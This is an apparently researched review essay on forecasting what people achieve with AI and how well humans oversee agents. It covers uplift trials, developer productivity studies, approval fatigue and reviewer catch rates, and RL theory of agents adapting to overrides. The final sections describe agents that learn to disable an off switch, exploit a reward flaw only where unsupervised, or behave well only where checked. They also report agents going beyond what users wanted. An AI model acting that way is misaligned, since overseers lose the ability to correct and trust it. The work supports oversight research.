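The study was small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each. Still, the gain is larger than 2.62-fold, the top of the laboratory trial's pooled interval, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

A more likely explanation is that the computer tasks required the kind of output a language model already produces. A novice could copy a correct answer without understanding it. In the laboratory, someone had to carry out the advice by hand, notice when it was wrong and know what to ask next.

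Even on computer-based tasks, novices using models generally scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 0.49, while novices using them scored 0.25. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. But a few participants had found questions from this test online, so the novices' advantage may not have come from working with the models. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

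How well a model's test score predicts what people achieve with its help also depends on what they can find without it. For one task, the researchers gave the participants the key scientific paper, and those with language models did no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58). This result is only suggestive, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help, but it fits the idea that a model adds little when people already have the information it would have given them.

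The novices also judged their own success poorly. Those with language models averaged only about 0.45 on answers they said they were 100% confident in. Asking users how well they are doing is therefore not a safe substitute for grading their work.

### Experienced programmers

Experts' predictions were even further off for skilled programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

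Thirty-four economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38% less. The developers doing the tasks expected 24% less. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After weeks of using the tools, the developers still estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

METR paid the experts up to $50 for accuracy, or $100 in about a third of cases. It deducted an amount that grew with the square of the error, but never paid less than zero. This floor makes the scoring rule improper, because an expert who is wrong enough to earn nothing loses no more money if the error is larger. The flaw probably matters little here, since the unpaid evidence supports the same conclusion and the developers were also too optimistic.

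The developers were much better at predicting how long a task would take than at predicting whether AI would help. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual completion times was 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. So people who know their work well can give a forecaster useful information about how hard it is, even if they are wrong about whether AI will speed it up or slow it down.

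Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Early tests suggested that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself, but left out necessary documentation and tests. Such a solution would pass a benchmark that checks only whether the core works, but a developer would still have to finish it.

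The result applies to experienced developers working on familiar projects with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues say AI may have saved time in other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR tried to update the result with newer tools in a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they don't trust the new data because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

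This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Suppose 10 tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 4 of them and makes no difference to the other 6. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If developers hold back 2 of the 4 tasks on which AI helps, it appears to save only 12.5%. Randomising the remaining tasks correctly doesn't fix this, because the missing tasks were excluded before randomisation.

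Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made the problem worse. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

With these caveats, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect. Based partly on interviews with developers, METR thinks AI probably sped them up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

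Developers' forecasts may still have partly predicted where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and estimates a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected to take substantially less time with AI. Developers also had the most reason to withhold those tasks from the experiment.

Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to match the result reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can test forecasts about a model upgrade, but not the economists' kind of forecast, because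 nobody works without AI.

Evidence from whole organisations is harder to interpret, but it also suggests that AI now saves time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

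A later improvement in the tools doesn't make the original forecasts right, because the experts were predicting what early-2025 tools would do for these developers.

### Misjudging the baseline and the user

To predict what people will achieve with AI, an expert has to estimate what they would achieve without it. Small errors in that estimate compound when success requires several steps. Suppose three independent tasks each have a 40% chance of success, so that 6.4% of people complete all three. A forecaster who puts each chance at 50% would predict 12.5%, nearly double the true figure. The tasks in the laboratory trial were neither equally hard nor independent, but modest errors on each could have had a similar effect.

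Experts can also underestimate unaided people. Active Site's planners assumed that novices would struggle to grow cells without someone to show them how, but 55% of the internet-only group succeeded, far more than anticipated. The overall forecast was still too high because the other tasks were much harder than expected.

Even without AI, the programmers worked quickly on code they knew, so AI had less time to save and could easily add more time than it saved. AI slowed them down more on tasks they were more familiar with. METR had told the experts about the projects and the study design, but the experts may have given too little weight to the programmers' experience.

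The other likely error is to assume that people can use whatever information the model has, but users in the medical-advice trial often couldn't. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. People who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use alone might not have helped.

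Between the second and the eighth week, laboratory participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. The programmers remained optimistic. This may be because a failed experiment is obvious, whereas a programmer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI.

Trials may also understate what people eventually achieve. The co-author writing for METR notes that users may need time to learn to use a model well, and that it can take months for others to build useful tools around it. A forecast could therefore be too high for an eight-week trial but about right for use a year later, so experts need to know which to predict.

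### Forecasts from 2026

In both trials, a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than the typical expert's forecast of AI's effect. The same forecast would have been badly wrong for Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks, and would probably do worse today with better models. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters have also tended to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science.

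Language models can now make such forecasts too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their predictions with results that came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting zero gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035. The models' stated ranges contained the actual results about as often as they should, and were wider for harder questions.

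This is good evidence that a forecaster who sees only a study's plan can predict its results more accurately than by assuming no effect. However, Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with human experts answering the same questions, and the studies cover economic interventions in general, not AI assistance specifically. Whether the models would avoid the experts' mistakes about AI assistance has not yet been tested.

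Users' own forecasts will be harder to score, because a follow-up survey next year could show only whether people feel as productive as they expected. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable and predicted that it would make it 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured time savings, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

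After learning the results, the laboratory forecasters predicted a median success rate of 7% for people with language models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. But only four of 77 people succeeded in the 2025 trial, so the true rate that year could have been anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The forecasters had also seen one another's earlier predictions, so their close agreement may mostly reflect a shared starting point.

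The experts' revised forecasts could now be too low. Parry and colleagues say that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. If newer models are also better at explaining what to do and spotting a novice's mistakes, a repeat of the trial could show a larger benefit than the experts now predict.

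## Predicting when a person will approve, interrupt or take over

To stop a bad action by an AI system, a supervisor has to be looking, notice the problem, judge it correctly, decide to act, and act in time. The chance of stopping it is the product of five probabilities:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{looks}) \times P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{judges correctly}) \times P(\text{acts}) \times P(\text{in time}).$$

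Each probability covers only cases that passed the previous steps. Subtracting their product from one gives the share of bad actions that nobody stops, the last of the three factors multiplied together to calculate harm.

Small losses at each step compound. A supervisor who succeeds 90% of the time at each of the five steps stops only 59% of bad actions, and one who succeeds 80% of the time stops 33%. Perfecting one step, so that the first supervisor never looked away, would raise the share only from 59% to 66%.

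The multiplication can also mislead, because a model and its reviewer often find the same things difficult. Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of obviously bad commands but only 20% of those that look plausible, and a new model makes far fewer obvious mistakes:

| Bad commands per 100,000 sessions | Obvious | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model proposes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Of these, run | 5 | 40 | 45 |
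| New model proposes | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, run | 1 | 40 | 41 |

The new model proposes 40% fewer bad commands than the old one, but only 9% fewer run. With the old model, 45% of bad commands got past the reviewer. A forecaster who applied that rate to the new model would predict that 27 bad commands will run, but the actual number is 41.

Adding a second reviewer with the same weaknesses also helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates. If their misses were independent, about 20 of the old model's 100 bad commands would get past both. In this example about 33 do, and nearly all of those are plausible.

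### Where checking fails

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured a similar chain. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent, and told them that the built-in checks covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that these checks didn't catch.

| What happened in tasks with a hidden defect | Tasks | Share of previous row |
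|---|---|---|
| All such tasks | 71 | – |
| The participant did more than the required check | 65 | 92% |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. A forecaster who assumed that people find their agent's mistakes when they check its work would have predicted over 90%.

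The largest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which makes the checks more likely to repeat the code's errors.

The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so a catch rate measured on one kind of error may not predict the rate for another. The share also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced programmers, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

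Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore make a careful reviewer look inactive.

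The overall rate of 39% may not carry over to ordinary work. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, probably far more than most users see. Participants also learned halfway through how their first solutions had done, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. Another, however, put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Trust and attention

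Researchers studied these problems in other automated systems long before language models. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research described *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. People also tend to lose attention when they watch a reliable system for a long time, which researchers call *vigilance loss*.

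Whether people intervene depends on how much they trust the system, as well as on whether it has made an error. In the Python experiment, some tasks contained a defect that visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after one of these tasks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the older finding that people check less after a system has worked well.

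If this pattern is real, forecasters need to consider the order of events. Two agents with the same error rate could do different amounts of damage if one makes its mistakes in clusters, while users are alert, and the other spaces them out.

Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people could read a log of every step and take control at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts still ended with a wrong answer.

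The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A forecaster can't conclude that reviewers will let fewer errors through just because a new display makes them faster.

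### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users choose full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (unbroken stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

These trends are compatible because a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent while it works. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in automatic ones. If the automatic share rises from 20% to 40%, the average interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though nobody behaves differently within either kind of session.

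Anthropic interprets the trends as experienced users changing strategy, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It says the trends may also reflect experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more input, and that some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their liking, since it starts everyone on manual approval.

Heavy users may also have been different from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. An occasional user may behave differently after the same number of sessions.

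A forecast that applied new users' approval and interruption rates to all users would overestimate how many actions people review in advance and underestimate interruptions by almost half.

Neither rate measures how many bad actions people stop. Suppose manual approval stops 60% of bad actions, and new users stop 10% of those in automatic sessions by interrupting. With 20% of sessions on automatic approval, users stop 50% overall. Once that share reaches 40%, they have to stop 35% of the bad actions in automatic sessions to keep the overall rate at 50%. They may well do that, but we can't tell from the published interruption rates.

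Many interruptions have nothing to do with a dangerous action. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. An interruption can also come after the agent has already run a damaging command.

How much an agent does between prompts affects how hard it is to interrupt in time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, with about 5 in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Damaging commands probably result mostly from decisions about how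 to do the work, which people mostly leave to the agent.

Using these expertise ratings to predict who will correct the agent would be partly circular. Claude assigned them by reading the transcripts, and one of the things it looked for was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

Fewer interventions can also mean that the model has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A forecaster who saw only the drop in interventions couldn't tell whether people had become careless or had less to correct.

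### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 1 in 1,000 proposed commands is damaging, a reviewer who rejects every damaging command and no others accepts 99.9% of them all, while someone who never reads the prompts accepts 100%. The acceptance rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how many damaging commands people catch.

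To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, someone has to insert them on purpose. In a test described by the software developer Simon Willison, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of them. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt. Real users might catch more, because paid testers may care less about the outcome than people working on their own projects. But the commands in the test should have been easy to recognise, which could have raised the rate.

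Smaller studies suggest why people approve so often. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The reason matters for a forecast because someone who trusts the agent may become careful again after a failure, whereas someone tired of prompts may need fewer of them.

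Some prompts are hard to judge even for people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These counts don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because we don't know how many trouble-free sessions used it.

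When an automated check replaces the person, a forecaster needs to know its miss rate. Anthropic's auto mode uses a language model to review actions that simple rules don't already allow. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

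The 52 cases were also ones that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The automated check might miss those more often too. Anthropic tries to reduce shared errors by hiding the agent's explanations from the check, so that they can't lead it to approve something it shouldn't. The check still tends to go wrong where a person might, by treating a vague request such as "clean up the PR" as permission for something more drastic.

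Auto mode also changes which decisions reach people. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user. People see fewer requests, and most come from sessions where something unusual has happened. A catch rate measured on the old, mostly harmless prompts may not apply to these requests. According to Hyrax, a company that sells tools for managing AI-written code, Anthropic's data show that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

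### Predicting when web users step in

A forecaster can try to predict whether a person will intervene at a particular step instead of using one average rate. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with CowPilot, a browser agent that some of the same researchers had built. Twenty people each did 10 set tasks and 10 of their own choice, such as comparing flight prices, and could take control at any point.

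The researchers described each person by how often they intervened, how many of the steps they did themselves, how late they stepped in, and how often they handed control back. A clustering algorithm sorted them into four groups:

- *Hands-off* users rarely intervened.
- *Hands-on* users intervened often, usually late in the task, and alternated with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users made short, early interventions and returned control.
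- *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

These groups are based on only 20 people, so they are a convenient description rather than established types. They also depend on how someone has already behaved, so a forecaster has to watch new users work before assigning them to a group.

The researchers then trained language models to estimate $P(y_t = 1 \mid \text{history, current page, proposed action})$, where $y_t$ is 1 if the person intervenes at step $t$. They tested the models on 251 steps, and a person intervened in about 15% of them. The table shows accuracy and the F1 score for interventions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) and recall (the share of actual interventions that the model predicted).

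| Method | Accuracy | F1 for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 0.853 | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 0.147 | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.198 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 0.231 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.681 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 0.239 | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 0.853 | 0.302 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%. For Gemma, the figure is in percentage points, since accuracy rose from 0.239 to 0.853. But never predicting an intervention would also give an accuracy of 0.853, and the trained model's F1 score is only slightly better than that of always predicting one. The model has learned something about when people intervene, but not enough to forecast individual interventions reliably.

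The test also leaves out the hands-off users because they had no interventions to predict. This makes sense for training an agent to ask for help at the right moment, but it removes the people whose agents run with the least supervision. A forecaster who applied the remaining users' intervention rate to everyone would overestimate how much oversight agents get.

Training separate models for the three remaining styles mostly helped. However, the hands-on model predicted the takeover group's interventions better than that group's own model did, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 interventions. The researchers also built a browser agent that asks for input when it predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original users had rated CowPilot. This suggests people like being asked at better moments, but the ratings don't measure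 how well the model predicts what users would have done unprompted.

Errors alone don't determine when people intervene. Participants also stepped in because the agent had ignored an unstated preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, or couldn't operate a complicated page. Agents also often recover from errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of web and desktop agents and found that the agents recovered unaided from 725 of 1,403 errors. The share was lower for the web tasks, at 66 of 201. A supervisor who waits after seeing an error may therefore be judging sensibly, and a forecast that equates errors with interventions would predict too many interventions.

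### Predicting when people take over from robots

Robot researchers face the same problem when they simulate human supervisors to test learning algorithms. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. Just before a takeover, the robot had usually stopped making progress, but its actions were about as good as at other times. This result conflicts with the common assumption that people take over when the robot's current action looks worse than the best available one.

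The researchers turned this into a simple rule:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid \Delta < \delta) = \alpha, \qquad P(\text{takeover} \mid \Delta \ge \delta) = \beta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the robot's recent progress, an estimate of how much closer to success it has come over a fixed number of steps. If $\Delta$ is below the threshold $\delta$, the simulated supervisor takes over with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$. On held-out human data, the rule did better than the alternatives:

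| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the real takeover rate | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| The current action looks suboptimal | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Little recent progress | 0.18 | 0.61 |

The progress rule finds about three fifths of the takeovers, but more than four out of five of its predictions are false alarms. These scores may be slightly too favourable, because Teegavarapu and colleagues say they also tuned the rule on held-out data. Predicting takeovers would be even harder with a coding agent, because nobody has a comparable measure of how close a half-finished program is to success.

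A rule can predict individual takeovers poorly and still be useful for comparing algorithms. Four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors that followed one of three takeover rules. The progress rule exactly reproduced the ranking obtained with human supervisors (a Spearman correlation of 1.0), while the other two gave different rankings. For example, a method that mostly imitates human corrections looked better when simulated supervisors reacted to suboptimal actions.

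Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But this is only one comparison, it involved four people, and two of the six methods are closely related versions of the researchers' own. The match is also only in the order of the methods and doesn't show how often each would succeed under human supervision.

Forecasters need to predict whether a takeover will help, as well as whether it will happen. In one robot study, people's corrective actions implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, by the researchers' measure, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations people gave from the start. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Some of these may have been necessary detours, but a forecast that assumes every takeover helps will be too optimistic.

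## How a trained system adapts to being overridden

When a user blocks a coding agent's command, the immediate effect is that the command doesn't run. If the developer later trains the agent on sessions like that one, the block can also change which commands the agent proposes. This is a problem for a forecast that multiplies how often a model attempts bad actions by the share nobody stops, because the rate of attempts then depends on how often people stop them.

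Whether a system can adapt to being overridden depends on when people intervene. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) distinguishes interventions made before a system settles on its policy (its rule for choosing actions) from those made afterwards. Training can adjust the policy to overrides that occur during training, but once the policy is frozen, it can't adapt even if an override makes its choices pointless.

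### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, the developer's numerical score for that action. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the system carries out the action its policy picks.

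*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how human intervention can change what a system learns to do. A warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because its designers care more about the boxes outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers never wanted it to learn anything about rain.

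### Four objectives that come apart

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard Markov decision process to cover overrides. In its *modified-action Markov decision process*, the executed action comes from a distribution $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ instead of directly from the policy $\pi$. If nobody intervenes, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. If a supervisor forbids some actions, $P_A$ gives them zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the others. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent somewhere else before deciding whether to let it act.

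Without overrides, the usual training objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they can lead to different ones.

*Direct reward maximisation* looks for the policy that earns the most:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right].$$

Evolution strategies work this way, trying many policies and moving towards those with higher returns. Proposition 1 states that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal in the environment with overrides. This follows from the definition, because the rewards an agent collects include the effects of every override.

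*Bellman optimality*, the basis of the algorithm Q-learning, requires

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and the policy picks the action with the highest $Q$. According to Proposition 2, the solution is the optimal policy for the same environment *without* overrides. The reason is simply that $P_A$ appears nowhere in the equation, which assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action.

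Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next action the agent takes, which is ambiguous when actions can be overridden. The *virtual policy value* draws $a'$ from the policy $\pi$. $P_A$ again drops out, so Proposition 3 gives the same result as for Bellman optimality.

The *empirical policy value* draws $a'$ from $P_A$, using the action that was executed. Proposition 4 states that, for any given policy, the resulting $Q$ values are correct for that policy as executed, overrides included. This holds because substituting the executed policy gives the ordinary equation. But the agent still picks its current action as if nobody would override it. It therefore tends to avoid states where a supervisor will step in, without changing what it would try once there.

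This last objective may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the supervisor overrides a certain action only if the policy picks it every time. If the policy picks the action less often, the action looks like the best one, so the policy should always pick it. But then the supervisor overrides it, which makes it a bad choice.

### A supervisor who blocks the better-paid action

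Suppose a coding agent has to update a customer database. It can work on a copy, which earns a reward of 2 and ends the session, or open the live database. A careful update to the live database earns 3, and a quick one without a backup earns 5. A supervisor blocks 9 out of 10 quick updates, and a blocked update ends the session with a reward of 0. The agent has to choose in two states, and we can ignore discounting.

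| Objective | At the start | In the live database | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Opens live database | Careful update | 3 |
| Bellman optimality | Opens live database | Quick update | 0.5 |
| Virtual policy value | Opens live database | Quick update | 0.5 |
| Empirical policy value | Works on the copy | Would try the quick update | 2 |

An agent that maximises reward directly compares the average rewards of whole policies. Opening the live database and choosing the quick update earns only $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ on average, so the agent chooses the careful update. Under Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value, the quick update is valued at 5, as it would be without the supervisor. Under the empirical policy value, the quick update also looks best once the agent is in the live database. At the start, however, opening the live database is valued at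 only the 0.5 that the agent will actually get on average, so the agent works on the copy.

The four policies lead to very different forecasts. Under Bellman optimality, the agent attempts a quick update in every session, and 10 in 100 go through. If the company then freezes the policy and removes the supervisor, all 100 go through. Under direct reward maximisation, none go through before or after this change. If training instead continued without the supervisor, all of these objectives would lead to the quick update.

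Q-learning ignores the blocks because it credits each reward to the executed action. A blocked session counts as a reward of 0 for stopping, so only the quick updates that get through affect the value of that action. If the developer instead records the action the agent *requested*, the blocked sessions lower that value to 0.5 and Q-learning switches to the careful update. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can choose between these two treatments, provided the override depends only on what the policy does in the current state. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how often people intervene and how the training data record an override.

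### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved a version of the Q-learning result for interruptions. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after repeated interruptions during learning, it ends up acting as it should if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Seeking them can also cause problems, such as when a self-driving car learns to rely on a supervisor who won't be there after training.

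"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. A small change fixes Sarsa: when the agent updates its values, it draws the next action from its own policy. The paper also shows how to build a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run that agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist being shut down.

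These guarantees require the agent to keep trying every action. If a supervisor blocks an action every time, the agent never executes it and can't learn its value. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of an interruption approach 1 only gradually. Langlois and Everitt likewise prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policies described above if the agent executes every action infinitely often in every state.

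### How the algorithms behaved

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in small simulated environments. In the first environment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Either way, it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation and forces it to abort if it would exploit the flaw there.

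The other two environments are based on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017). In one, the agent has to pass a spot where a supervisor stops it half the time, but it can prevent this by first taking a detour to disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

| Algorithm | Objective | Supervised task | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
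|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | Acts for real, always exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | Acts for real, always exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Stays in simulation, exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Direct reward maximisation | Acts for real, exploits only there | Yes | No |

All four algorithms matched the theory. On the supervised task, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. On the off-switch task, individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

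The whisky column shows that an agent that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage it does to itself. Evolution strategies earned the most on the supervised task, but only by behaving well where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer Q-learning there, because its constant failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. A fall in the number of overrides could therefore mean that the agent has become safer or that it has learned what the supervisor checks.

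Earlier work had suggested that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which policy it learns about. Drawing on Orseau and Armstrong, Leike and colleagues describe algorithms that learn about a policy other than the one they are following, such as Q-learning, as safely interruptible, and those that learn about their own policy, such as Sarsa, as generally not. Virtual Sarsa is an exception because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides therefore depends on its objective, not on which policy it learns about.

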